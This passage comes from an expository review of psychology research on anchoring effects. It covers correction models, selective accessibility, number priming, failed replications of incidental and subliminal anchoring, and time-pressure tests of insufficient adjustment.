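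In one study, participants solved 22 easy arithmetic problems and then estimated how many they had answered correctly. The analysis included only people who had answered all 22 correctly. In others, students solved mazes or walked up a flight of stairs, or the experimenter showed them anagrams one at a time. The anchors came afterward, in the usual two-question procedure:

| What people estimated | True number | Anchors | Average after low anchor | Average with no anchor | Average after high anchor | Anchoring index |
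|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagrams received | 20 | 10 and 30 | 17.8 | 19.9 | 22.5 | 0.23 |
| Problems solved | 22 | 11 and 33 | 16.5 | 15.9 | 29.2 | 0.58 |
| Stairs climbed | 23 | 11 and 35 | 19.9 | 23.2 | 28.0 | 0.34 |
| Mazes completed | 18 | 9 and 27 | 13.0 | 16.1 | 18.6 | 0.31 |

These are ordinary anchoring indices, calculated from the published averages. The low anchor for arithmetic problems had no visible effect, perhaps because people who saw no anchor already underestimated how many they had solved.

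Because participants might have taken the anchors as hints from an experimenter who knew the answer, Cheek and colleagues repeated two of the studies with absurd anchors. They asked some people whether they had climbed more or fewer than −31 stairs, and others the same question with 77. The average answers were 25.3 and 34.5. With anchors of −128 and 172 for the arithmetic problems, the averages were 19.7 and 24.1, but that difference was no longer significant when the analysis included people who had made mistakes or failed attention checks. The stairs result is therefore the stronger evidence that an anchor can affect what people report about themselves even when they don't find it believable.

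The maze study also tested whether self-knowledge reduces the effect. Students worked in pairs. One solved mazes while the other watched, and both estimated how many the solver had completed. The anchors affected solvers and observers to a similar degree. But the test is limited because the observers had watched every maze and may have known almost as much about the number as the solvers did. Comparing solvers with people who had seen only part of the session would be a better test.

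In Cheek and colleagues' experiments, a fresh memory of the events was not enough for people to recognize and remove the anchor's effect. The experiments did not measure detection directly, because the researchers did not ask participants whether they felt the anchor's influence.

### Correcting for an influence that people have to guess

People who can't detect the size of an influence may still try to correct for it. Duane Wegener and Richard Petty developed the flexible correction model to describe how they do this. According to *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998), people first have to look for a possible source of bias and find one. They then need a theory of which way it pushes their judgment and how strongly. Finally, they have to be willing and able to correct their judgment accordingly.

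On this model, people correct for the influence they believe in, which may differ from the influence that actually occurred. The weight equation shows what can go wrong. Suppose again that the anchor is 3,500 and the estimate is 2,800, and that people correct by putting the weight they assume into the equation:

| Actual weight | Assumed weight | True unanchored estimate | Corrected estimate | Result |
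|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 2,500 | 2,722 | Under-correction |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 2,500 | 1,750 | Over-correction |
| 0 | 0.3 | 2,800 | 2,500 | A bias where there was none |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 2,500 | 2,864 | Correction the wrong way |

The assumed weight in the last row is negative because the person believes the anchor pushed the estimate away from it. People who received the false warning about physicians may have believed this, since they were told that a large number would lower their estimates.

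This would help explain the mixed results in Wilson and Brekke's 1994 review. In a passage quoted on the economics site Econlib (2010), they report that making people aware of a bias sometimes removed it, sometimes led them to correct too little or too much, and sometimes changed nothing. Results should vary in this way if people rely on their own theories, because some theories are more accurate than others.

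*Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast* (Strack, Schwarz and colleagues, 1993) gives an example of over-correction. Students classified tones as high or low and wrote down words presented with them. For some students, these included words about being friendly and helpful; for others, words about being dishonorable. Half of the students then answered a few questions that reminded them of the tone task. Finally, all of them heard about Thomas, a research assistant who gives a struggling friend the questions for an exam, which could seem either helpful or dishonest.

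Without the reminder, students liked Thomas more after the friendly words (6.10 on a 9-point scale) than after the dishonorable ones (4.95). With the reminder, the order reversed, with ratings of 5.60 after the friendly words and 6.95 after the dishonorable ones. The reminded students probably suspected that the words had influenced their impression, so they adjusted their ratings too far in the other direction.

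The reversal calls for caution because Strack and colleagues had not predicted it and each group had only about 20 people. They also never asked anyone to correct, so the correction is inferred from the ratings. When students described Thomas in their own words, the reminder removed the effect of the earlier words but did not reverse it.

Petty and his coauthors explicitly asked people to correct for a possible bias. Students at Ohio State University read a speech in favor of compulsory final exams by someone who had either praised or insulted the university's students. When the exams would start soon and the students could concentrate on the arguments, liking the speaker made little difference to how persuaded they were. But when the experimenters asked such students not to let their feelings about the speaker influence them, the unpleasant speaker became more persuasive than the pleasant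 one, apparently because the students corrected for a bias they did not have.

This is weak evidence by itself, because the experiment had only 56 students in eight groups. Petty and colleagues also separately analyzed the students who took part after Ohio State lost a football game to the University of Michigan, the speaker's former employer. The request had no effect on those students.

Over-correction also appears in judgments that resemble real decisions. Strack and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which mock jurors saw incriminating evidence and then learned it was invalid. These jurors considered the defendant less guilty than jurors who had never seen the evidence. *Overcorrection* describes a study in which people preferred a job candidate whose file had included a negative letter, later found to be irrelevant, to an otherwise identical candidate without one.

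None of these experiments used numerical anchors. The groups warned about their identification number corrected too little or not at all. This fits the flexible correction model if people expect anchors to have little effect. The model implies that a warning that greatly exaggerated the effect of anchors could make people over-correct.

Strack and colleagues describe another way to correct a judgment, which does not require knowing the size of the influence. People can set the suspect information aside and judge again from what else they know. A juror who learns that a witness lied, for example, could reconsider only the remaining evidence. But this works only if the suspect information has not affected what remains. Someone who ignores the number 1,200 and thinks again about redwoods may still rely on facts that the number helped bring to mind.

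## Does the anchor change what memory brings to mind?

Selective accessibility is the theory that comparing a quantity with an anchor makes facts consistent with the anchor easier to recall. *Anchoring Revisited* (2014) described it as "currently accepted as a sufficient explanation" for anchoring effects. It would also explain why deliberate thinking does so little to reduce them. The evidence for the theory has become much weaker since 2014.

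Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, illustrate the theory with the Mississippi River. Suppose a woman has to say whether the river is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, and then has to estimate its length. According to the theory, she goes through four steps:

1. She tests whether the river is 3,000 miles long. The question asks only whether it is longer or shorter, but people tend to test a possibility by supposing that it is true.
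2. She searches her memory for facts that would fit. She might recall that the river runs from the north of the United States to the southern coast. She is less likely to think about the stretch within Louisiana, which tells her little about whether the whole river is 3,000 miles long.
3. Because she has just used these facts, they stay easier to recall than other things she knows about the river.
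4. When she has to estimate the length, she relies on whatever comes to mind most easily. These facts suggest a very long river, so her estimate is high.

If the anchor had been 200 miles, she would have thought about Louisiana instead, and her estimate would have been lower. In *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, Chapman and Johnson (1999) proposed a similar account, in which people think more about what the anchor and the object have in common and less about how they differ.

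The search in the second step is a sensible way to answer the comparison question. It causes problems only because its results carry over to the next question, where there is no reason to focus on 3,000 miles.

The theory does not cover every case. If the woman knows that the river is 2,350 miles long, she can answer both questions from that knowledge, and the anchor should not affect her. If the anchor is 25,000 miles, she can reject it because no river is that long, without thinking about the Mississippi in particular.

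### How sound reasoning could give a biased estimate

An example shows why this process would be so hard for System 2 to correct. Suppose the woman knows ten facts about the river, five suggesting a length of about 2,800 miles and five suggesting about 1,200. If she weighted them equally, she would estimate 2,000 miles.

But people seldom recall everything they know, so suppose only five facts come to mind. After an anchor of 3,000 miles, four of the five suggest a long river, and the average of all five is 2,480 miles. After an anchor of 200 miles, four suggest a short river, and the average is 1,520. The anchoring index is 960 ÷ 2,800, or about 0.34, even though she averaged the facts correctly both times.

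If she checked her reasoning, she would find nothing wrong with it, because each fact is true and relevant. To correct her estimate, she would have to know which facts she would have recalled without the anchor. Strack and Mussweiler argue that people may not notice the anchor's influence because they produce the biasing information themselves.

This would explain why rewards for accuracy have so little effect. It also suggests that people could counter anchoring by deliberately searching for facts that count against the anchor, as they do in the consider-the-opposite method.

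### Changing the question after the comparison

If an anchor works through the facts it brings to mind, it should have less effect when those facts are irrelevant to the estimate. Strack and Mussweiler tested this with 32 students at the University of Würzburg. Half answered questions about the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin, and half about Cologne Cathedral. For example, a student might compare the height of the Gate with 150 or 25 meters, then estimate its height or width. The researchers told the students that the anchors were random.

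| Building | Second question | Average after high anchor (m) | Average after low anchor (m) | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brandenburg Gate | Same dimension | 82.5 | 30.0 | 0.42 |
| Brandenburg Gate | Different dimension | 45.0 | 32.3 | 0.10 |
| Cologne Cathedral | Same dimension | 272.5 | 88.8 | 0.71 |
| Cologne Cathedral | Different dimension | 105.5 | 101.3 | 0.02 |

The anchoring effect nearly disappeared when the dimension changed. This is hard to explain if the number alone causes the effect, because 150 is the same number whether the next question is about height or width. But each average in the table comes from only about four people, and other theories could also explain the result. For example, someone who takes 150 meters as a hint about the Gate's height has no reason to take it as a hint about its width.

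In a second experiment with 32 students, the object changed instead. Students who compared winter temperatures in the Antarctic with −20°C later estimated Hawaii's winter temperature at 22.3°C, while those who considered −50°C estimated it at 23.3°C. Similarly, students who considered a later birth year for Aristotle estimated an earlier one for the philosopher Immanuel Kant. Strack and Mussweiler concluded that the students had contrasted the second object with what they recalled about the first, so Hawaii seemed warmer after thoughts of extreme cold.

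However, Sleeth-Keppler (2004), in *The Effects of Anchor-Based Semantic Priming on Judgmental Anchoring*, describes a simpler explanation proposed by Wong and Kwong, which is that people remember such anchors without the minus sign. Then −50 would be the larger number, and the higher estimates for Hawaii would be ordinary anchoring. The same explanation works for the philosophers, because the anchors for Aristotle were 90 BC and 600 BC, and the students who considered 600 BC gave Kant the later birth year.

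### What response times can show

Strack and Mussweiler also timed the answers of 67 students. Some anchors were plausible, such as 890 kilometers for the length of the Elbe, a German river, while others were absurd, such as 45,000 kilometers. If students have to think about the Elbe to judge a plausible anchor, they should take longer to judge it than an absurd one, but then estimate the river's length faster because the relevant facts are already in mind.

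The results fit this prediction. The typical comparison took about 7.2 seconds with a plausible anchor and 6.5 seconds with an absurd one. The estimate that followed took about 4.4 seconds after a plausible anchor and 6.6 seconds after an absurd one. These times are converted from the published logarithms. Students who spent longer on the comparison tended to be faster with the estimate when the anchor was plausible (r = −0.21), but the two times were unrelated when it was absurd.

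Later experiments found similar patterns. *Hypothesis-Consistent Testing and Semantic Priming in the Anchoring Paradigm* (Mussweiler and Strack, 1999) reported four studies supporting the theory. In one of that year's experiments, people who had to rush the comparison then took longer to make the estimate, as if they had less material ready. In another, which Sleeth-Keppler describes, people estimated the length of the Mississippi faster after a plausible anchor than after an absurd one, but the reverse was true for the length of the world's longest river. This would make sense if people reject an absurd anchor by thinking about rivers in general.

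These experiments suggest that people reuse the thinking they did for the comparison, but they do not show that this thinking was biased toward the anchor. Someone who had recalled a balanced set of facts about the Elbe would also have already had relevant facts in mind when making the estimate.

The absurd anchors were also a problem for the theory. They changed estimates at least as much as the plausible ones did, although people should be able to reject them without recalling anything specific. Mussweiler and Strack later proposed that people first adjust from an absurd anchor to the nearest value they find believable, and then test that value in the usual way. This accounts for the result by adding a step from the theory's main rival, insufficient adjustment.

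### Recognizing words after an anchor

Mussweiler and Strack (2000) provided more direct evidence in *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks*. They used a lexical decision task, in which people see strings of letters and decide as quickly as possible whether each one is a word. People usually recognize a word faster if they have just been thinking about something related to it, so their speed can indicate what they were thinking about.

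In one experiment, German participants compared the average temperature in Germany with a high or a low anchor. They recognized words such as "beach" and "sun" faster after the high anchor, and words such as "snow" and "frost" faster after the low one. In another experiment, participants compared the average price of a German car with 40,000 or 20,000 marks. They recognized the names of expensive brands such as Mercedes and BMW faster after the higher price, and those of cheaper brands such as VW faster after the lower one.

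Mussweiler, Englich and Strack (2004), in *Anchoring effect*, call experiments of this kind the most direct support for the theory. They also describe one in which people compared their own general knowledge with a high standard. Afterward, thoughts of being knowledgeable came to mind more easily when they concerned the participants themselves, but not someone close to them. This would mean that the comparison brings up facts about the object being judged and not just a general idea such as "high".

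Sleeth-Keppler's own experiments suggest the opposite. In one, participants considered plausible or absurd anchors for Gandhi's age and then did a lexical decision task with words related to youth and old age. The absurd anchors made the matching words easier to recognize than the plausible ones did. According to the original theory, an absurd anchor should bring few facts about Gandhi to mind, because people can reject an age of 140 without thinking about him.

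Sleeth-Keppler proposed that the anchor simply makes people think of a general word such as "old" or "long". In another experiment, such words produced a similar shift in estimates without any anchor. If this explanation is right, people may recognize "beach" faster after a high temperature because they are thinking about heat, rather than because they have searched their memories for evidence that Germany is warm.

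### The tests that failed

In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory of anchoring*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) tried to reproduce a central finding from Mussweiler and Strack's 2000 paper. They treated the finding as a possible sign of whether selective accessibility was at work in a given experiment. They failed to reproduce it in four experiments, and a fifth, which used a different method, also produced no evidence for the theory.

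Harris and colleagues also concluded that some earlier tests of the theory had a shaky theoretical basis, and advised against using this one as a signature. Their result is therefore less damaging to the theory than it first appears, because it is unclear whether the theory predicts a positive result on this test. But if the test is poor, the positive results from 2000 were also weak support for the theory. If the test is good, the repeated negative results count against it.

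Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, tested this more directly. After the comparison with the anchor, participants named an example from the category they were judging. If a high anchor makes high examples easier to recall, people who have seen a high anchor should name high examples more often. However, the examples they named were no closer to the anchor than expected by chance.

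However, people who named examples with high values also gave higher estimates. This fits the fourth step of the theory, in which people base their estimates on what comes to mind, but it does not prove it. A person who already believes that cars are expensive might both name an expensive brand and give a high estimate. The experiment did not find a link between the anchor and the examples, and without that link the theory cannot explain anchoring.

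A defender could reply that naming an example is not the same as recalling facts about the object itself. Someone thinking about how long the Mississippi is might still name a short river when asked for an example. This objection is reasonable for questions about a single object but less convincing for averages, because Mussweiler and Strack themselves used car brand names to measure what people had in mind about the average car.

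### Evidence in the theory's favor

The best recent support comes from three online experiments, with about 600 people each, in Bahník and Strack (2016), *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*. The experiments tested a prediction that other theories do not obviously make, that an anchor should have no effect if it brings up only facts people would have recalled anyway.

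In one of them, participants compared the average annual temperature in New York City with 102°F or −4°F, then estimated its average winter or summer temperature. A high anchor should make people think of hot days. This should raise their estimates for winter, but it should not change their estimates for summer, because anyone asked about summer thinks of hot days already. The averages below leave out the highest and lowest fifth of the answers:

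| Anchor for the annual temperature | Estimate for winter (°F) | Estimate for summer (°F) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 82.7 |
| 102°F | 35.1 | 81.5 |
| −4°F | 30.4 | 78.4 |

The high anchor changed only the winter estimates, and the low anchor changed only the summer ones. An experiment on car prices found a similar pattern. After people considered whether an average new car costs more or less than $100,000, their estimates for a small city car rose from about $17,200 to $21,400. An anchor of $1,000 did not lower the estimates, presumably because people already think of cheap cars when asked about small city cars.

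In each of these results, the anchor that had no effect was also the one closer to the typical answer, so its effect might have been too small to detect. Bahník and Strack therefore ran another experiment on summer temperatures. An anchor of 102°F had no effect when people compared it with the annual temperature. It raised their estimates by about 3 degrees when they compared it with the summer temperature, so it was far enough from the typical answer to have a detectable effect.

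This is good evidence that the meaning of the comparison matters, but only indirect evidence about memory, because Bahník and Strack inferred what people were thinking about from the estimates they gave. When Bahník later asked people for examples, their answers did not show the expected bias.

Mussweiler and colleagues also describe an experiment in which the anchor still affected estimates people made a week after the comparison. Facts that someone has worked out about a river could plausibly stay easier to recall for that long. The number itself seems less likely to, because people come across many other numbers in a week.

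### Has the theory been falsified?

Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, state that the selective accessibility model "has been falsified", citing the experiments by Harris and colleagues and by Bahník. This seems too strong. Those experiments did not find biased recall where the model's supporters had reported or would expect it, but recall may be biased in ways that word recognition and lists of examples do not capture. However, a theory about what people recall eventually needs reliable evidence of what they recall, and the selective accessibility model lacks it.

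The pattern of conditions that strengthen or weaken anchoring is also a problem for selective accessibility. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found that insufficient adjustment and an account based on noise in people's judgments both fit the pattern better.

Searching memory for evidence takes attention, so people under cognitive load from a second task should find fewer facts that support the anchor, and the anchor should affect them less. Mussweiler and colleagues reasoned similarly when they cited a study in which sad people, who tend to think more thoroughly, showed more anchoring. In the metastudy, however, cognitive load made the anchoring effect larger.

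The theory can explain a larger anchoring effect as well as a smaller one if the second task also makes it harder for people to correct their estimates afterward, and if this outweighs the first effect. But then neither result supports the theory much. The evidence on cognitive load is also mixed, since the replications by Röseler, Bögler and colleagues found that it made anchoring neither stronger nor weaker.

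The experiments that changed the question still need an explanation, and several suggest that more than the bare number is involved. In *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring*, Harris and Speekenbrink (2016) found that an anchor can influence an estimate in different units, so its meaning matters. Both were later among the researchers who failed to replicate the theory's key result. An anchor's meaning could also affect estimates without changing which facts people recall, for example by giving a hint about the answer.

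### Can any number in mind act as an anchor?

Some psychologists have proposed a simpler process, called number priming, in which a number that is active in memory comes to mind as a possible answer to the next question, whatever that question is about. This would be automatic in a strong sense, because people would not have to test anything or search for facts. It would also mean that a street address or the price of lunch could distort an unrelated estimate.

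Wilson and colleagues looked for this effect in the first three studies of their 1996 paper. In the first, 116 students took part in a kind of quiz show. Some drew a slip of paper from a bag, and the number on it was always 1,930. They compared this number with either the number of countries in the United Nations or the number of physicians in the local phone book. Everyone then estimated the number of countries in the United Nations, which was 159 at the time.

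Among students who knew little about the subject, the anchor raised estimates even when they had compared it only with the number of physicians (r = 0.25, or about half a standard deviation). The effect was somewhat larger when they had compared it with the number of countries (r = 0.37), but the difference was not statistically significant. Selective accessibility cannot easily explain why the anchor would have an effect after the physicians comparison, because facts about local physicians have no bearing on the United Nations. But Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that students who had just compared the anchor with the number of physicians might have gone on to compare it with the number of countries.

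The second study, with 549 students, removed this possibility for most of the groups. Students in these groups copied an identification number of about 1,930, then checked something about it before estimating the number of physicians. Some checked whether the ink was red or blue, some whether the number had four digits, and others whether it was greater than 100 or greater than a number close to it. A final group compared the identification number with the number of physicians.

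The anchor tended to have more effect on students who had to pay more attention to it. The effect was large after the comparison with physicians (r = 0.48), moderate when students had compared the identification number with a similar number (r = 0.29), and small when they had only checked the color of the ink (r = 0.16). But checking the ink produced a statistically significant effect and checking for four digits did not, although neither task required much attention.

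In the third study, students copied numbers around 4,500, supposedly as a handwriting sample, and then estimated how many students at their university would get cancer in the next 40 years. Those who copied 35 numbers gave higher estimates than those who copied seven numbers or only words (r = 0.19). Copying seven numbers had no detectable effect. Copying 35 numbers did not affect answers to the other health questions that followed.

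Even if these results are taken at face value, a person would have to copy several pages of numbers to get a small effect on a single question, so they do not suggest that every number people happen to see affects their judgment. The evidence for that effect was also weak, because the key comparison in the third study only just reached statistical significance.

Wong and Kwong found clearer evidence for number priming in an experiment that Sleeth-Keppler describes. People considered whether an airport runway was longer or shorter than either 7.3 kilometers or 7,300 meters, which are the same length. They then estimated the price of a bus. Those who had read 7,300 gave higher prices.

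Mussweiler and Strack responded with an experiment on the height of a mountain. When people then estimated the height of the same mountain, it made no difference whether the anchor was in meters or kilometers. When they instead estimated the number of languages in the world, the larger number, in meters, led to higher estimates, as Wong and Kwong had found. On this evidence, the bare number matters mainly when the comparison is unrelated to the estimate. In most anchoring experiments the two are related, so number priming is a poor explanation for the standard effect.

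### Numbers that people never compare with anything

If number priming is real, even incidental anchors should affect estimates. In the best-known experiment, Critcher and Gilovich (2008) showed people a picture of a college football player whose jersey had the number 54 or 94, then asked how likely he was to tackle the opposing quarterback in an upcoming game. Those who saw 94 thought it more likely.

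Later researchers could not reproduce findings of this kind. FORRT's replication record lists two failed attempts to replicate Critcher and Gilovich's paper, *Incidental environmental anchors*. One was part of Many Labs 2, in which laboratories around the world repeated well-known experiments. It tested whether an incidental number changes people's estimates of a product's sales, and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.01 to 0.09), compared with 0.30 in the original. Any real effect is therefore probably tiny. In the other, Shanks and colleagues (2020) found no significant evidence that incidental anchors affect people's estimates of prices.

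The published literature on incidental anchors was misleading. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust*, the reanalysis on the Replication Index blog, found that 73 percent of the published tests were statistically significant. From the distribution of their results, it estimated that only about 6 percent of all the tests researchers had run would have been significant, close to the 5 percent expected if there were no effect. The estimate is uncertain, but even its upper limit of 26 percent is far below the published rate. Schley and Weingarten's meta-analysis also found reduced or null effects for incidental anchors.

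One of the stronger results in this literature comes from classic car auctions. Across 1,477 sales, a higher price for one car tended to go with a higher price for the next, an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations. But bidders pay close attention to prices and may infer something about the mood of the room from the previous sale, so this anchor is very different from a number glimpsed on a football jersey.

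A subliminal anchor appears too briefly for people to see it consciously. If such an anchor worked, it would be the clearest possible evidence of an automatic effect, because nobody can deliberately consider a number they have not noticed. Two published papers had reported subliminal anchoring, but their results conflicted. Mussweiler and Englich found it in 2005 when people took their time, while Reitsma-van Rooijen and Daamen found it in 2006 only when people had to answer quickly.

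Röseler, Schütz and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence against subliminal anchoring*, ran preregistered repeats of both experiments with larger samples. In the first, 165 people watched a string of flickering letters while the number 10,000 or 40,000 appeared ten times, for 33 milliseconds each. They then estimated the price of a middle-class car in euros. People shown 40,000 gave slightly lower estimates on average than those shown 10,000, but the difference was well within the range of chance. The original experiments had found an effect of 0.69 standard deviations.

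In the second, 170 people judged strings of letters while the number 10 or 90 appeared for 17 milliseconds at a time. They then estimated the probability of a disease outbreak in India. The original effect under time pressure was 0.87 standard deviations, but the effect in the replication was only 0.10, which was not significant.

The replications had some flaws. Participants in the first could identify the hidden numbers slightly better than chance, and the pandemic forced the researchers to move part of the second online. But a partly visible anchor should have been more likely to have an effect than a fully hidden one. The combined results put the effect between −0.21 and 0.22 standard deviations, so they ruled out effects as large as the original ones but could not rule out very small ones. Röseler and Schütz's team concluded that anchoring probably requires people to consider the anchor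 as a possible value.

### How automatic is the retrieval?

Kahneman's claim that System 1 retrieves anchored thoughts automatically could mean that a number affects people even when they don't consider it as a possible answer. The failed replications of incidental and subliminal anchoring are strong evidence against this interpretation. A shopper who walks past an expensive grill can probably add up the grocery bill without being misled by the grill's price.

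A weaker version, described by the theory of selective accessibility, is that the bias becomes automatic once people have compared a number with the quantity. But even on that theory, the process may not begin automatically. Strack and Mussweiler describe the comparison with a plausible anchor as an elaborate and time-consuming test, and Mussweiler and colleagues write that people deliberately retrieve the facts that fit a high anchor. If so, System 2 reasoning may help create the biased sample of facts that it later draws on. The only automatic part would be that those facts come back to mind when people make their estimates.

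An anchor may still affect what people retrieve from memory, and Bahník's experiment gives some reason to think that people base their estimates on whatever comes to mind. But nobody has reliably shown that the anchor determines what comes to mind, so automatic retrieval is weak support for the claim that System 2 has no control over anchoring. Nor is automatic retrieval needed to explain why warnings fail, because an influence of unknown size is hard to correct whether or not it works through memory.

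## Do people adjust away from the anchor and stop too soon?

The oldest explanation of anchoring is insufficient adjustment. Tversky and Kahneman suggested in 1974 that people start at the anchor, move away from it toward a better answer, and stop too soon. If they are right, deliberate correction has better prospects than if the anchor biases memory, because the adjustment is itself deliberate, and more time or effort should take people further from the anchor.

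Payment repeatedly failed to reduce anchoring, so many researchers stopped using the theory to explain the effect of provided anchors. Later results revived the theory, but some of them have failed to replicate.

### The adjustment loop

Epley and Gilovich described adjustment in 2001 using a general model of behavior called TOTE (test, operate, test, exit). As Röseler, Incerti and colleagues explain it, a person goes through these steps:

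1. Test whether the starting value is a plausible answer.
2. If it is not, move some distance away from it.
3. Test whether the new value is plausible.
4. If it is not, move again. Otherwise stop, and give that value as the estimate.

The bias arises because people usually find a range of values plausible, and they stop at the first one they reach. Suppose a man thinks the Mississippi could be anywhere from 1,800 to 2,800 miles long. If he adjusts from an anchor of 1,200 miles, he stops at 1,800. If he adjusts from 3,500, he stops at 2,800. Without an anchor, he might have said 2,300, the middle of his range. The two estimates differ by 1,000 miles and the anchors by 2,300, so the anchoring index is 0.43.

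People who know more should show less anchoring. A woman who knows the river is between 2,200 and 2,500 miles long would stop at one of those two values, giving an index of 300 ÷ 2,300, or 0.13.

Epley and Gilovich tested this idea in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006) by checking where estimates fell within the range that people considered plausible. When people had generated the anchor themselves, their estimates tended to fall in the half of the range nearer the anchor. Epley and Gilovich did not find this pattern with provided anchors. But Simmons and colleagues mention an unpublished study of their own in which provided anchors also produced it, especially when people were certain which way to adjust.

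The simple loop does not easily explain why more extreme anchors have larger effects. The man who stops at 1,800 miles should stop there whether he starts at 1,200 or 200. The theory can explain the difference only with another assumption, such as that people sometimes give up before they reach the plausible range.

The loop also implies that people should repeat any anchor they find plausible, but they seldom do. In one experiment by Simmons and colleagues, half of the anchors were plausible, such as 86°F for the average August high in Miami. Yet only 2.8 percent of all responses were either missing or equal to the anchor. The two-question procedure may explain this, because people who have just said that the answer is higher than 86 can hardly then answer 86.

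### A formula for adjustment over time

Röseler, Incerti and colleagues expressed the loop as a formula with three quantities: the size of each step (strength), the time between steps (pause) and the most steps a person takes (number). After t seconds, the distance from the anchor is:

adjustment(t) = ⌊t ÷ pause⌋ × strength, if t < number × pause

adjustment(t) = number × strength, if t ≥ number × pause

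The brackets mean that the result of the division is rounded down to a whole number, because an unfinished step does not count.

Suppose a student starts at 1776 to estimate when Washington became president. She moves 3 years every 2 seconds and takes at most three steps:

| Time since starting | Steps taken | Adjustment | Current estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0 | 0 years | 1776 |
| 2 seconds | 1 | 3 years | 1779 |
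| 4 seconds | 2 | 6 years | 1782 |
| 6 seconds or more | 3 | 9 years | 1785 |

Washington took office in 1789, so she ends up 4 years short no matter how long she has.

The formula does not include the plausibility test, so it gives the same result whether she stops after three steps because 1785 seems plausible or because she has lost interest. The difference matters for deliberate correction because encouragement might help someone who has lost interest, but someone who is satisfied with 1785 sees no reason to continue.

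The formula predicts that a short enough time limit will increase anchoring. With only 4 seconds, the student would answer 1782, which is 3 years closer to the anchor than her answer without a limit. A limit of 10 seconds would make no difference, because she would already have finished. A limit of 4 seconds would also make no difference if it made her take a step every second instead of every two. So if an experiment finds no effect of time pressure, the limit may have been too long, or people may have adjusted faster to meet it.

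The formula does not predict that people who choose to take longer will show less anchoring. One person might take six steps of 1.5 years in 12 seconds, and another two steps of 4.5 years in 4 seconds, and both would move 9 years. So Chaxel's 2014 finding that the time people took was unrelated to the strength of anchoring is not evidence against the model. Testing the model properly requires changing how much time people have.

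There is some direct evidence that people adjust in steps. In a 2020 study by Frech and colleagues, participants in a price negotiation scenario reported every adjustment they made. They moved in one direction and their steps got smaller, whereas the formula's steps are all the same size. In another study, people estimating the weights of animals also reported their steps, but the researchers had told them to move in only one direction. Asking people to report steps might also lead them to take steps when they would otherwise have gone straight to an answer.

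### Does more thinking produce more adjustment?

If adjustment takes effort, people who think harder should move further from the anchor, and distracted people should stop sooner. Epley and Gilovich reported several results that fit this prediction between 2001 and 2006, all with self-generated anchors.

*Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001) found that people could describe how they had adjusted from a starting value they had thought of themselves. It also found that people adjusted further when they shook their heads while answering than when they nodded, supposedly because nodding makes people readier to accept the value they have in mind.

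Epley and Gilovich later found that people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, adjusted further from anchors they had generated themselves. People who had been drinking alcohol or were under cognitive load adjusted less. According to Simmons and colleagues' summary of this research, these factors made no difference when the anchor came from someone else, which fit Epley and Gilovich's view that people adjust only from their own anchors.

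Röseler, Bögler and colleagues could not replicate the results for need for cognition or cognitive load, just as they could not for warnings. The failure for need for cognition is not very surprising, because measures of individual susceptibility to anchoring are so unreliable. That does not explain the failure for cognitive load, which experimenters can assign at random before comparing group averages. However, the load result came from only part of the project, which could have missed a small effect.

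*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found that cognitive load increased anchoring. The metastudy used provided anchors, for which Epley and Gilovich thought extra thinking made no difference, so the result does not clearly support their account. People may adjust from provided anchors too, which would explain the result, but would also mean that provided anchors are more like self-generated ones than Epley and Gilovich believed. Noise in people's judgments could also explain the metastudy's results, so an effect of load does not prove that people adjust in steps.

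The other evidence on load is mostly negative. Ball, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of cognitive load on economic decision-making*, repeated a 2015 experiment by Deck and Jahedi and analyzed results from 198 participants. In each anchoring trial, participants first memorized a number with either one or eight digits. They then picked a number between 20 and 80, which stayed on the screen while they had 10 seconds to count the S's in a 10-by-10 grid of 5s and S's. They could earn $12 for coming within five of the correct count and $22 for recalling the number they had memorized.

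The heavier load clearly made the task harder, as the share of counts close enough to earn money fell from 39.9 to 31.6 percent. The number on the screen strongly influenced people's answers, but the load did not significantly change that effect. The same was true in Deck and Jahedi's original data, where each additional point on the anchor raised the answer by about 0.07 with the light load and 0.10 with the heavy one, a difference well within the range of chance.

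Ball and colleagues' task is quite different from the usual procedure, though. Nobody asked participants to compare the anchor with the number of S's, and the letters were in front of them to count. A participant who runs out of time while counting may not be adjusting from the anchor at all.

Sleepiness offers another test, because people find it harder to think just after waking. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* reports that waking people during the night did not make anchoring stronger. The effect of load in the metastudy is probably real, but it seems to depend on the task or to be too small for most experiments to detect.

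### Four tests of time pressure

Time pressure tests adjustment more directly than a memory task does, because it should cut off the later steps. The early results conflicted. In *Anchoring-and-Adjustment During Affect Inferences*, a 2019 paper by Yik and colleagues, people inferred the feelings of characters in stories, and the anchors were words rather than numbers. In one experiment, time pressure increased anchoring, but only with high anchors.

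*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, describes two other results that conflict. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), by Rastogi and colleagues, people predicted students' performance with help from an AI system, and those with less time stayed closer to the system's prediction. Zong and Guo found that time pressure did not affect anchoring in consumers' price judgments. The first result may have little to do with adjustment, because relying more on advice can be sensible when there is no time to work out an answer.

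Röseler, Incerti and colleagues then ran four preregistered studies with 898 participants in total. All four used provided anchors:

| Study | Participants | Task | Time allowed | Did estimates move toward the anchor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | Type the lengths of rivers | 2 minutes in total, or no limit | Yes |
| 2 | 290 | Mark distances between cities on a line | 4, 10, 16 or 22 seconds per question | No, they moved away from it |
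| 3 | 60 | Choose which of two numbers matches the letters in a grid | 1 second per question, or no limit | No clear effect |
| 4 | 368 | Type answers to general-knowledge questions | 7 seconds per question, or no limit | Yes |

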